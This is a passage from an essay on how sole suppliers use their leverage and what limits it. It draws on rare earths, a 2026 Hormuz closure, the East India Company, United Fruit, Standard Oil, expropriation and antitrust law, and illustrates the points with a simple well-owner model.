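There are good reasons to expect China's leverage to fade. Rare earths aren't scarce, and the market is small enough that a rich government could easily pay to replace China's supply completely. The United States has begun to do this. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its chief product, nearly twice the market price at the time. The same year, Lynas started producing dysprosium in Malaysia, becoming the first company to do so commercially outside China. Even while these plants are small, they could do a lot to help a country that China singled out, because so much of a supplier's leverage comes from its last few points of market share.

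Every use of the controls also strengthens the case for spending money on other sources of supply. Before 2025, a car company could save a few dollars per car by buying only from China. Now it has to weigh that saving against the cost of an idle factory.

People made much the same forecast after 2010, and it was mostly wrong. Prices soared and investors reopened the American mine. Then prices fell, the mine's owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015, and the next owner sent the ore to China for processing. Users had wanted an alternative, but once the scare passed they didn't want to pay for one. Japan did pay for alternatives, but more than a decade later it still bought most of its rare earths from China.

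China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift, so new mines don't help without new refineries outside China. China's suspended October rules would restrict the equipment and know-how needed to build them. Dysprosium and terbium are even harder to source elsewhere than the lighter rare earths, because most of their ore comes from southern China and Myanmar. Beijing can also slow its rivals by granting most export licences and keeping prices low, which makes each new plant abroad look like a waste of money. Clayton and colleagues describe this cheap-export strategy.

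The price guarantee is the best reason to think this time will be different, because it addresses the problem that ruined Molycorp. But it covers only one company and mostly the lighter metals. China's leverage over those metals could be much weaker within several years if governments keep paying. Its leverage over the heavy ones will probably last well into the 2030s, since a plant takes years to build and there is little ore elsewhere for it to process. Meanwhile, two-month extensions give buyers little reassurance.

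### Closing a strait

Iran has spent much of 2026 deciding who can ship oil through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow way out of the Persian Gulf, even though it doesn't produce most of that oil. About a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas normally goes through the strait. After American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader on February 28, Iran attacked ships there and later laid mines. Ferragamo reports in *The Strait of Hormuz* that traffic initially fell by 70 percent, and that one energy consultancy rated the loss of oil as three times larger than in 1973. The United States responded by blockading Iran's ports.

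The world lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil between the start of the war and November, according to IEA figures in Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). That averages more than 10 million barrels a day, or about a tenth of world supply. Asian countries that buy from the Gulf had fuel shortages and blackouts.

For all that damage, Iran has won very little that lasted:

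- An interim agreement in June ended the fighting and the American blockade, and Iran let some ships through. MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026) counts 25 crossings on June 18, against about 120 a day before the war. The truce collapsed on July 8.
- The United States reimposed the blockade within days. Trump also proposed that America charge ships a 20 percent fee of its own, and dropped the idea a day later, according to Alashray, Elwelly and Ramadan (2026), in *US resumes Iran port blockade, while Trump scraps proposed Hormuz shipping fee*.
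- In August, Iran and Oman discussed a deal that would have put Tehran in charge of all ships entering the Gulf. Hafezi and Azhari (2026), in *Proposed Hormuz deal would give Iran control of inbound traffic, sources say*, call this one of the biggest concessions yet to Iran, but the parties still had important details to settle.
- In October Iran set seven conditions for reopening the strait (The National's *Iran says Strait of Hormuz will not reopen* (2026) has the announcement), and in late November it was still ordering the strait shut "further", as Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026) reports.

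Meanwhile the closure has become less effective. Six months into the war, tanker traffic was still down 90 percent, according to Hilotin's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint*. In mid-November, traffic of all kinds was about 65 percent below normal, according to Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026). Gulf producers were exporting oil under military escort and with ships' tracking signals switched off. Ship & Bunker's *Brent Down 16% On The Week As IEA Signals Return To Surplus* (2026) reports that world supply had overtaken demand for the first time since the war began and that oil had dropped to about $96 a barrel.

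Iran's control of the strait has a weakness that control of production would not, because the oil's owners are among those it harms, and they have the money and the motive to find other routes. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) says that Gulf producers are pursuing new pipelines with room for about 7 million barrels a day, though these will take time and could also be attacked. If the danger persists, the IEA thinks the need for oil through the strait could fall from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million in 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). This is one possible case, not a forecast, and Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, notes that the agency's main scenarios for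 world energy hardly changed.

If Iran gains anything lasting, it may be a precedent for choosing whose ships can pass. Brookings' *Chokepoints and coercion* (2026) warns that passage through such straits could depend on a country's political relationships instead of a general right of transit. Ships from countries on good terms with Tehran would then get through, while others would wait or pay.

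### What separates success from failure

| Episode | Share controlled | Main demand | What the supplier got | How users adapted | Cost to the supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton, 1861–62 | 80% of British imports | Recognition as a country | Nothing | Stocks, then India and Egypt | Export income in wartime |
| Arab oil, 1973–74 | 40% of oil outside communist countries | Israeli withdrawal | Statements, more urgent American mediation | Swapped cargoes, later new fields and stocks | None for a decade |
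| Russian gas, 2021–23 | 45% of EU imports | Rouble payments, an end to sanctions | Some rouble payments | Shipped gas, Norway, lower use | Its best gas market |
| Rare earths, 2010 | 97% of mining | A captain's release | His release, perhaps for other reasons | Australian supply, thriftier use | Some sales to Japan, later |
| Rare earths, 2025–26 | Over 90% of refining | Lower tariffs, fewer export limits | Part of both | New plants, mostly unfinished | Very little so far |
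| Hormuz, 2026 | Passage of a fifth of oil and gas | An end to the blockade, a say over shipping | A three-week truce | Escorts, other producers, planned pipelines | Blockade and air strikes |

A market share of 40 or 80 percent did not decide any of these cases on its own. The outcome also depends on what the supplier asks for and how long it takes to replace the supply. Suppose the well's owner locks it to make the council give his brother a job. The town loses 10 a month carting water and needs six months to dig a new well, so it will lose 60 if it refuses. If it counts giving the brother a job as a loss of 40, it will give in. If the owner wants to pick the mayor, which the town counts as a loss of 100, it will refuse. If the new well would take only three months, the town would lose 30 by refusing, so it would refuse to give the brother a job too.

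The demands in the table vary greatly in size. Recognising the Confederacy could have brought Britain into a war, and abandoning Ukraine would have left the European Union facing a stronger Russia on its border. No amount of cotton or gas would have justified those concessions. The demands that suppliers won were much smaller, and concerned a statement about the Palestinians, a fishing captain and a tariff that had existed for a few months. Studies of economic sanctions show a similar pattern, though most sanctions involve nothing indispensable. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues rated about 200 cases from the twentieth century and found at least partial success in about half of those with modest aims, but in only about 30 percent of those with major ones. Robert Pape argued in 1997 that only five of the 40 successes in their earlier counts were genuine, so the difference between large and small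 aims is more believable than either percentage.

How fast users can switch matters only relative to how long the supplier can wait. Britain needed more than a year to replace much of the South's cotton, and the Confederates could have waited that long if they had been rich and at peace. Europe needed about a year to get by without most Russian pipeline gas. Fifteen years after the first scare over Chinese rare earths, the world still hadn't replaced them, and a factory that runs out of the magnets made with them stops within weeks.

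Cutting off supplies can also cost the owner money. If the well's owner loses 4 a month in sales, locking the well for six months costs him 24, and by the end the town has its own well and never needs to buy from him again. China's magnet exports were worth roughly $3 billion in 2024, less than a thousandth of its total exports, so it could restrict them for years without noticeable loss, which also makes its threats credible. The Arab producers made money from their cut-off, while the Confederates gave up their main source of income and Russia gave up a market it had spent fifty years building.

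A supplier already fighting for survival may accept losses that would normally make it back down. Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz closed for months while the blockade was badly damaging its economy. But in September, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), that damage was pushing Iranian officials towards a deal in stages. The deal was held up because neither side wanted to give up its leverage first.

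## Has a private supplier ever come to govern?

The Confederates, the Arab oil producers and Iran all used a supply to put pressure on another government. A company that wanted to govern would have to go further and take over taxes, courts and soldiers. The English East India Company did this in Bengal by winning battles, and its trading monopoly helped pay for the soldiers. People in Bengal did not submit to the Company out of need for something it sold.

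### A trading company with an army

The East India Company's original monopoly excluded only other English merchants, so in London it was the only lawful supplier of Indian cloth and, later, Chinese tea. In Bengal it was one of several foreign buyers, along with the Dutch and the French, and it paid mostly in silver because Indians wanted few English goods. If either side depended on the other, the Company probably depended more on Bengal.

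The East India Company defended its position in London with loans and bribes, but these never gave it control of the English state. In 1695 Parliament investigated the bribes and sent Sir Thomas Cooke, who had run the Company, to the Tower of London.

The East India Company's power in India grew with its army. War with France in the 1740s led it to recruit Indian soldiers in large numbers. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj-ud-Daulah, captured the Company's post at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the post, and in June 1757 he beat Siraj-ud-Daulah at Plassey with about 3,000 men. Clive had arranged for one of the enemy commanders, Mir Jafar, to hold back his troops and take the throne. In 1764 the Company won again at Buxar, against a coalition that included the Mughal emperor, whose empire had been falling apart for decades. The next year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect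 Bengal's taxes.

*Economy of India under Company rule* notes that the Company was short of trained administrators, and for several years it left most of the tax collecting to Indian officials. But the taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more people for the Company to tax. By the 1820s the Company had an army of more than 200,000 men, most of them Indian. The French company had the same kind of trading monopoly in its own country, but it lost its wars and ended up governing very little of India.

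Only after it had won power in Bengal did the Company monopolise something that everyone there needed. It took over salt production in 1772. Kanda (2010), in *Environmental Changes, the Emergence of a Fuel Market, and the Working Conditions*, describes how the system worked from the 1780s:

- The Company banned private salt-making and private imports. It also banned the obvious substitutes, such as the ashes of certain plants.
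- It fixed the supply at about 3 million maunds a year. That is roughly 112,000 tonnes, or about three kilograms for each person in Bengal and Bihar.
- From 1788 it auctioned the salt to merchants in Calcutta, who bid against each other for a limited quantity.

Salt became the Company's second largest source of revenue. The Company could raise the price by limiting supply, as any monopolist can, and could also treat its competitors as smugglers. It seems to have wanted money from salt more than obedience. Once it had sold the salt to the highest-bidding merchants, it couldn't easily cut off a troublesome village, and it already had soldiers to enforce obedience.

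Parliament brought the Company under control in stages. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a financial crisis in London, the Company ran short of cash and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, but also passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their letters from India. In 1783 the Company campaigned against a much tougher bill. The king turned the House of Lords against the bill and dismissed the ministers behind it. The new prime minister, William Pitt, was the Company's ally, but in 1784 he set up a Board of Control, run by ministers, with authority over the Company's government in India.

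Parliament then ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. According to *A History Of Indian Taxation*, the House of Commons tried to declare the salt monopoly unlawful in 1853, but the Lords removed the clause. In 1857 much of the Company's Indian army rebelled, and the next year the Crown took over the government of India. The salt monopoly continued for another five years.

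The Company could help bring down a government in London, but the next government still had power over it. The Company needed the navy and depended on Parliament to renew its charter, and its directors and most of its shareholders lived within reach of the courts. No institution in Bengal had similar power over the Company, and a letter from London took about half a year to arrive.

### Bananas, railways and hired soldiers

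Around 1900, Central American governments were poor, in debt and eager for railways. Some paid for them with land. Visualizing the Americas' *Banana Republics* cites Honduras, which in 1902 granted a large concession to a Philadelphia businessman in return for five miles of track. In Costa Rica, the American contractor Minor Keith planted bananas beside his railway to feed his workers, then found he could export them. His plantations became part of the United Fruit Company in 1899.

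*Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020) reports that United Fruit held more than 1.3 million hectares in Latin America by 1930. Its railways and wharves probably mattered as much as its land. Growers have to get bananas onto a ship within days, before they rot, so a company that owns the only railway to the port can decide which growers stay in business.

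In Honduras a banana company came close to choosing the government. In 1910 the country was negotiating a treaty with the United States under which American bankers would refinance its debts and take repayment from its customs duties. Samuel Zemurray, later president of United Fruit, owned a smaller rival, Cuyamel. He was importing material for a railway and didn't want to pay duty on it. *A dispatch from the banana wars* (Sen, 2024) retells *Fortune* magazine's 1933 account, in which Zemurray backed a former president, Manuel Bonilla, who sailed from near New Orleans with two American mercenaries on an armed yacht. They shot their way through the port defences, and Bonilla became president again and gave Zemurray every concession he asked for.

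*Fortune* simplified the story a little. According to the history of Honduras on Country Studies, an American mediator chose an interim president, and Bonilla then won an election. The Honduran congress had also voted down the bankers' treaty in January 1911, during the fighting. Bonilla hardly needed persuading, because according to Country Studies, the banana companies had already gained tax exemptions and permission to build wharves and roads during his first presidency.

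In 1911 Zemurray was competing with several other companies, including United Fruit, which had just entered the country, so he was far from being a sole supplier. He succeeded because he could pay for a small armed force in a country whose government could barely defend its own ports. Bonilla died after little more than a year in office, and for years afterwards there were rumours that one banana company or another was backing the latest revolt.

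### Guatemala in 1954

United Fruit had a much stronger position in Guatemala. It was the biggest landowner, and it controlled the only railway and the main Atlantic port. President Jacobo Arbenz still passed a land reform in 1952 that took much of the company's unused land. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) reports that the government offered about $600,000, based on the low value the company had declared for tax purposes, but United Fruit wanted many times more.

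In June 1954 a few hundred men under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas invaded from Honduras. The CIA had organised the operation and supplied planes and radio propaganda. The invaders fought badly, but the Guatemalan army refused to keep defending Arbenz, who resigned on June 27. Castillo Armas gave United Fruit its land back.

Historians disagree about how much the company mattered to Washington's decision, according to a History Cooperative review of the dispute. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer called the company's role decisive and thought the administration would probably have ignored Guatemala without it. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had been a partner in a law firm that worked for the company, and he and his brother Allen, who headed the CIA, owned shares in it. The company's publicists also boasted of planting stories about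 communism in Guatemala.

Historians who worked in the archives have mostly disagreed. Richard Immerman concluded in 1982 that American officials had mistaken Arbenz, a nationalist, for a communist, and had not needed the company to tell them he was one. Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed Arbenz's widow and leading Guatemalan communists, found in 1991 that Arbenz really was close to the communists, though Moscow did not control them. José Manuel Fortuny, the former communist leader, told Gleijeses, "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas." American officials worried less about the company's land than about peasants organising through the land reform.

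The CIA's history of the operation, released in 1997, also plays down the company's role. CIA officers rejected one possible leader partly because he was United Fruit's lawyer and would have made the invasion look like a favour to the company. And on July 2, 1954, five days after Arbenz resigned, the American Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, which the company would surely have prevented if it had controlled American policy.

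Archival evidence suggests that United Fruit's interests were a secondary motive for the 1954 coup. The company's publicity may still have helped shape what officials and newspapers believed about Arbenz, and no one can know what would have happened without it. Either way, United Fruit's control of the railway and the port could not protect its land from an elected government. The company got the land back because the United States, a much stronger state, overthrew that government.

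### Workers who could leave

United Fruit was the only employer in its part of Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984, and its workers had to live on its land. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) found that, despite the company's power over them, people who lived there had a higher standard of living than their neighbours outside, and that the difference lasted for decades after the company left.

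They compared households on either side of one stretch of the company's border, which the government had redrawn in 1904, roughly along a river. The land on both sides was much the same, so later differences probably came from the company. Their *Supplement to "Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development"* (2022) extends the comparison to every part of the border where the land was alike on both sides. Between 1973 and 2011, about 45 percent of households in that sample were poor, meaning they lacked some basic need such as decent housing or schooling. Households inside the border were about 10 percentage points less likely to be poor than those outside. As a check, they moved the border a few kilometres on paper, and the difference disappeared.

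The company spent so much on hospitals and schools to keep its workers, according to its own reports. In 1922 its medical department complained that labourers earned a little money and then went home or moved elsewhere. Many could earn good wages picking coffee at harvest time. A report for 1925 recommended gardens, schools and entertainment for workers' families, to persuade them to stay.

This plantation case is an example of Emerson's theory. According to the published study, the company invested more where workers could move more easily. In the 2020 draft's model of the whole economy, the company raised Costa Rica's welfare by 2.9 percent, but would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they fit with studies of forced labour elsewhere, which mostly find lasting harm.

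The study doesn't measure whether workers could organise or vote as they liked, so they may have lacked political freedom despite their better housing. But the company had limited power over the rest of the country. From 1912 to 1931 it employed on average less than 5 percent of Costa Rica's labour force, so most people could earn a living without it.

### Standard Oil

Market share alone is not enough to produce political rule. By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined around 90 percent of American oil, when millions of households lit their homes with kerosene. Yet it went no further toward governing than either company did.

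Much of this position came from transport. In 1872 Rockefeller and some other refiners made a secret deal with the railways, through a front called the South Improvement Company. The railways would refund part of what members paid to ship oil and give them part of what their rivals paid. When the plan leaked, the oil producers of western Pennsylvania combined and refused to sell to the members. The railways gave up the deal within weeks, and the state cancelled the company's charter. But Standard kept getting private discounts because it shipped so much. When rivals built a long-distance pipeline in 1879 to get round the railways, Standard built its own and soon controlled most of the network.

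Standard Oil also bought political help. The journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd joked in 1881 that Standard had done everything with the Pennsylvania legislature except refine it. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst released letters showing that Standard had paid Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio tens of thousands of dollars while he was in office. Foraker said the payments were legal fees, much as FirstEnergy's payments to Sam Randazzo a century later went to his consulting companies. The letters helped end Foraker's Senate career.

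The money let Standard delay state control. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust that joined it to the group's other companies. Standard complied slowly, then regrouped in 1899 under New Jersey's more permissive laws. A single state found it hard to control a company that could move its legal home to another state.

The federal government didn't have this problem. Standard's executives had given more than $100,000 to Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign, but his administration sued the company two years later. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up the company, and it split into 34 companies. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about two-thirds, partly because of new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere. Rockefeller kept his stake in the new companies and became richer as their shares rose, but no one ran them as a single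 business any longer.

Standard Oil had a larger share of an important market than Zemurray did, but it had no soldiers and faced courts that could enforce their orders. The East India Company had its own army and governed people far from any state that could restrain it. The banana companies worked in countries with weak governments, and the decisive force came from mercenaries in 1911 and the CIA in 1954. Three famous companies can't prove a rule, and most monopolists never try to govern. Still, market share is a poor guide to how far each company's political power went, while weak or distant government and access to armed force fit all three cases well.

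### Landlords and votes in Chile

An employer can have political power without an army if he can see how his workers vote. Until 1958, Chilean parties printed their own ballot papers, so anyone voting Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. Landlords registered their estates' permanent workers, the *inquilinos*, to vote and went with them to the polls. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) measured what happened when Chile introduced a single official ballot.

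Their theory assumes that a landlord can't watch how hard each man works. Suppose a man could earn 60 on his own. If the estate also pays him 60, he loses nothing by being fired and may as well be lazy. The landlord therefore pays him 80. Being fired would now lose the man 20, so the landlord can threaten to fire him for voting the wrong way as well as for idling. If the man would give up only 5 to avoid voting against his own party, he will vote as he is told, though the landlord may have to raise his pay slightly to keep him working hard.

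This is another gap in Wagner's argument that a supplier who already takes all of the buyer's gain through the price must pay the buyer to obey. The landlord can't take all of a worker's gain, because a worker with nothing to lose wouldn't work. The theory also implies that land prices included the value of controlling the workers' votes.

Chilean estate workers had a lot to lose, since their alternatives outside the estate were migrant labour or the nitrate fields of the northern desert. They also couldn't easily organise, because Chile had banned farm workers' unions and the police often backed the landlords.

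The 2006 version of *Land and Power* uses results from 246 municipalities. Between the 1957 and 1965 elections, the right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by about 30 percentage points in places with many estate workers and by about 16 in places with few. In Colchagua province, their share fell from 70 percent to under 23. Before the reform, the right-wing vote was about 6 points higher where estate workers' share of the electorate was 14 points higher. By 1965 there was no such relationship.

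The Christian Democrats were also growing fast in those years and appealed to rural voters, and many more people registered to vote. The statistical results are also weaker when the comparison is limited to municipalities in the same province. But estate workers could hardly have switched to the Christian Democrats in such numbers if their landlords had still been watching how they voted, so the party's rise isn't really an alternative to the ballot as an explanation.

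The landlords had never governed alone. They supplied votes to parties that had to share power with urban groups. The right still won the presidency in 1958, a few months after the reform, by 33,416 votes. Under the new ballot, the landlords kept their land and control of the jobs on it. They could evict a worker for his politics, as before, but could no longer learn his politics from his ballot paper.

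## What breaks a supplier's hold?

Farmers needed nitrogen for their crops and armies needed it for explosives, and the best source was the saltpetre of Chile's Atacama Desert. In the 1890s Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. About forty years later it was a minor producer.

### Finding a substitute

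Other sources, such as ammonia recovered from coke ovens, had cut Chile's share to a little over half by 1913. A more serious rival was ammonia made by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen. The German chemist Fritz Haber made it in his laboratory in 1909, and the chemical company BASF was making it in a factory by September 1913.

Before the First World War, Germany bought about a third of Chile's nitrate. The British navy closed the route when the war began, and by 1915 Germany was getting none. Germany built far more capacity to make synthetic nitrogen compounds, including a huge plant at Leuna that opened in 1917. Some people have said that without synthetic nitrogen, Germany would have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915, though its coke ovens and the nitrate its army seized in Antwerp also supplied nitrogen.

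Chile had not threatened anybody, and it benefited from the war at first, when Allied demand for munitions raised its nitrate exports to a record of almost 3 million tons in 1916. But the new synthetic plants kept producing after the war, and other countries built more. By the early 1930s Chile supplied at most a tenth of the world's nitrogen. The synthetic process had taken four years to get from the laboratory to a factory, and it took nearly twenty more to displace Chile.

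The threat of being cut off makes users look for substitutes even when the price is low. Suppose a town with one well could develop a new kind of pump for 100, which would then supply water at 6 a unit. The town uses 10 units a year. If the well's owner charges 5 a unit, the pump seems pointless. If he charges 9, it would save the town 30 a year and pay for itself in under four years. But suppose he charges 5 and the town thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that he will lock the well and do 300 worth of harm. The pump would then spare the town an expected 30 a year in harm, while its water would cost only 10 a year more.

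The wartime allies fit this pattern. *The Nitrogen Industry* (1922) reports that France, the United States and Italy all built nitrogen plants during the war, and criticizes Britain for being the only great power still without one. Britain also had the least to fear, because its navy controlled the route from Chile.

Nitrogen was an unusually good candidate for substitution, since air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen and the synthetic product does the same job as the mined one. Crops also need phosphorus, which nobody can make or replace. Morocco, with the part of Western Sahara it controls, has about two-thirds of the world's known phosphate reserves. It mines a much smaller share of what the world uses, so it isn't a sole supplier today, but if it became one, its customers would have no synthetic substitute. A payment network is hard to replace because a new one is of little use until other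 banks join, even though any competent company can write the software.

### Taking the supplier's property

A government that has no substitute for a supplier's well can seize it. The American economist Raymond Vernon's 1971 theory of the obsolescing bargain explains why seizure gets easier with time.

Suppose a company offers to spend 100 drilling a well. It could drill in any of five towns, so one town attracts it by promising to let it keep 30 a year. Once the company has drilled, it can't move the well. Running the well costs 5 a year, and the company will keep pumping as long as it keeps slightly more than that. The town can therefore raise its taxes by almost 25. If the townspeople have learnt to run the pump, they no longer need the company.

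The oil nationalisations of the 1970s are the standard example. Algeria, Libya and Iraq took over much of their foreign-owned oil between 1971 and 1973, Venezuela followed in 1976, and Saudi Arabia had bought out its American partners by 1980. But the companies had sunk their money decades earlier, so Vernon's theory doesn't explain why governments waited. Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, suggest that the threat of force deterred them. Britain and the United States had helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, in 1953, after he nationalised a British oil company. By the late 1960s both powers were pulling back overseas, and seizures became much more common from 1968.

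Seizing an oil company usually costs a country money in the end, because foreign companies tend to get more out of the fields. In *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) argue that governments do it anyway when a high oil price makes the immediate gain larger than the later loss. In a hypothetical example, a seizure would bring the government 60 this year but cost it 80 in later years, so it leaves the company alone. If the oil price then doubles, the seizure would bring in 120, but the later loss would still be about 80, because nobody expects the price to stay so high. A tax that rose with the price would suit both sides better, but no one could enforce the deal if the government broke it.

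Three economists studied oil nationalisations from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak, and this held when they compared each country with itself at other times. In a VoxEU column, they count 73 cases up to 2002, most of them in the 1970s, so something else about that decade could explain part of the result. But nationalisations almost disappeared while oil was cheap in the 1980s and 1990s, and returned in Venezuela, Bolivia, Ecuador and Russia when prices rose again.

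The economist Thomas Andersson noticed that governments in general nearly stopped nationalising foreign companies after the mid-1970s. Vernon's theory seems to predict the opposite, since governments should get steadily better at running the companies themselves. In oil, at least, governments had little left to nationalise by then.

Companies also learnt to protect themselves by investing more slowly. If the company in the example drills four small wells over ten years instead of one large one now, a town that seizes the first well won't get the other three. Toews and Troya-Martinez found this kind of delay at nearly 3,500 oil and gas sites. Where rulers faced few checks, companies took about two years longer to reach two-thirds of a site's output. The gap did not exist in the early 1960s and opened after 1968, which suggests that fear of seizure caused it. By a rough estimate, the delay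 cost the average country with weak institutions $120 million a year. Governments seized fewer than 5 percent of foreign-owned firms in developing countries between 1960 and 1976, and the researchers think delayed investment is part of the reason.

A sole supplier of know-how is harder to expropriate. Vivoda (2008) cites Robert Grosse's view that governments bargain best when more than two or three companies could do the job. If only one company can repair a town's pump, a town that seizes the pump will soon have a broken machine. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reports that manufacturers, especially in high technology, mostly kept their bargaining power because governments wanted the next product as well as the current one. In Mexico, foreign car makers became stronger after they arrived, as local firms came to depend on them.

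Foreign allies help too. The American company Kennecott had built up allies at home and abroad by the time Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, and it got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which hadn't built up such support, got nothing at first.

A domestic owner has less protection, as the case of the Russian oil company Yukos shows. In 2003 Yukos produced about a fifth of Russia's oil. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the country's richest man and was funding opposition parties. Armed agents arrested him that October, and he spent ten years in prison. The authorities then charged Yukos more than $20 billion in back taxes. In December 2004 they auctioned its largest production unit to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought days later. An international tribunal concluded in 2014 that Russia's real aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets,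 and awarded the company's former shareholders $50 billion.

HSBC could refuse the British government in 2008 because it earned most of its money elsewhere. Khodorkovsky's oilfields were all in Russia, and his wealth made him a target but gave him no way to resist arrest.

### Making the supplier serve everyone

A law can leave the supplier in place but restrict how he uses his position. English courts long ago required innkeepers and ferrymen to serve any traveller who could pay. In 1887 Congress banned American railways from giving favoured customers the kind of private discounts that had helped Standard Oil.

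If the well's owner has to sell to every household at one posted price, he can't cut off the family that campaigns against his brother. He can still threaten to close the well to everyone, but then he would lose all his sales and hurt his friends along with his enemies. A price cap needs to be paired with this duty to sell to everyone, because otherwise he may ask for political favours in place of the money he can't charge.

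American antitrust law has a narrower remedy, the essential-facilities doctrine. In 1983 an appeals court applied it to AT&T, which had refused to connect a long-distance rival, MCI, properly to its local telephone networks. Stanford University's *The AT&T Breakup* lists what a competitor had to prove:

- A monopolist controls the facility.
- The competitor could not reasonably build its own.
- The monopolist has denied it access.
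- The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

In 1973, the Supreme Court required Otter Tail, an electricity company in Minnesota, to sell power to towns that wanted to run their own local networks. The company had been refusing to do so. The Justice Department counts the case among a few exceptions to the rule that a company need not deal with its rivals.

The exceptions have since become harder to use. In a 2004 case about Verizon's telephone network, the Supreme Court said it had "never recognized such a doctrine", in a passage quoted by Project DISCO. The Court added that the doctrine has no purpose where another law already guarantees access, as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 did for Verizon's rivals. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) calls the current American standard for such cases "virtually impossible to satisfy".

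Even a generous version of the doctrine would do little for ordinary users, because it protects competitors. A household that the well's owner refuses to serve would have a claim only if it wanted to sell water itself. A court that orders access also has to set a price, so it has to ask the company about its costs, as a regulator would.

### Emergency orders and their limits

Governments have blunter tools for emergencies. The American Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs any other way without seriously disrupting supply to civilian buyers.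 The president can also offer loans, subsidies and promises to buy, which can create new suppliers. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would allow priority orders only in declared emergencies.

President Harry Truman tried to go further in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike, and he believed a stoppage would endanger the war effort in Korea, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in June. The workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

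The ruling limits presidents who act alone. Truman's order did not rely on any particular statute, and in 1947 Congress had considered authorising seizures in labour disputes and refused. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion, which Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* quotes, became the usual guide in later cases. Jackson wrote that a president has the most authority when Congress has authorised the action, less when it has been silent, and the least when he goes against its will. He put the steel seizure in the last category. If Congress had passed a law allowing the seizure, with compensation for the owners, Truman would probably have won.

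### What users can do for themselves

Users can store the resource, buy it jointly or pay for a second source. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of their net imports, which gives them time to find other sellers. Users can't store a service such as a satellite connection, however.

Private companies usually store too little. They pay every year to keep stock and hope to profit from it in a shortage. But when a shortage comes, the government may cap prices or share out whatever is left, as Washington did with fuel in 1973. A company that stocked up may then do little better than one that didn't.

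Joint purchasing follows Emerson's advice to combine, but it is hard to sustain. If the well's owner offers half-price water to the first household that leaves the buyers' group, some household will take it. In 2023 the European Union began pooling gas companies' orders and inviting sellers to bid for the combined demand. The companies could still buy on their own, and a year later the EU's auditors could not tell whether the scheme had achieved more than the ordinary market would have.

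A second supplier costs more at the start. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing, for up to $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for up to $2.6 billion, to carry astronauts. When Musk threatened in 2025 to retire SpaceX's Dragon, Boeing's spacecraft was still not ready for regular flights, so NASA had only one working supplier despite paying for two. Hiring both still helped, because with Boeing alone NASA would have had no working supplier.

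Paying for an alternative also runs into the free-rider problem. Suppose a new magnet plant would lose 20 before it could compete, and would then be worth 8 to each of four car makers. Together they would gain 32, but none will pay 20 to gain 8. Even a company that stood to gain 25 might wait, hoping another would pay. A company that does pay has higher costs than its rivals every year until the existing supplier cuts them off. A government can end the waiting by covering the loss with taxes, as the Pentagon is doing with its price guarantee for American rare earths, though governments can also wait for each other.

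Countries can instead spend too much, each building an alternative that only its own people can use. Shared systems break up this way in the model by Clayton and colleagues.

Suppose six towns share a waterworks that costs 60 a year to run, so each pays 10. A town could have its own well for 17 a year. Five of the towns would each pay 6 a year to be free of the waterworks' owner, and the sixth, which has quarrelled with him, would pay 9. The sixth town leaves, because the 10 it pays for water plus the 9 it would pay to be free of him is more than the price of a well. The other five now have to pay 12 each. Adding the 6 that each would pay to be free makes 18, so they leave as well. All six end up with wells that cost 102 a year altogether. Counting the value each town puts on being free of the owner, the town that left first is 2 a year better off than before, and each of the others is 1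 worse off.
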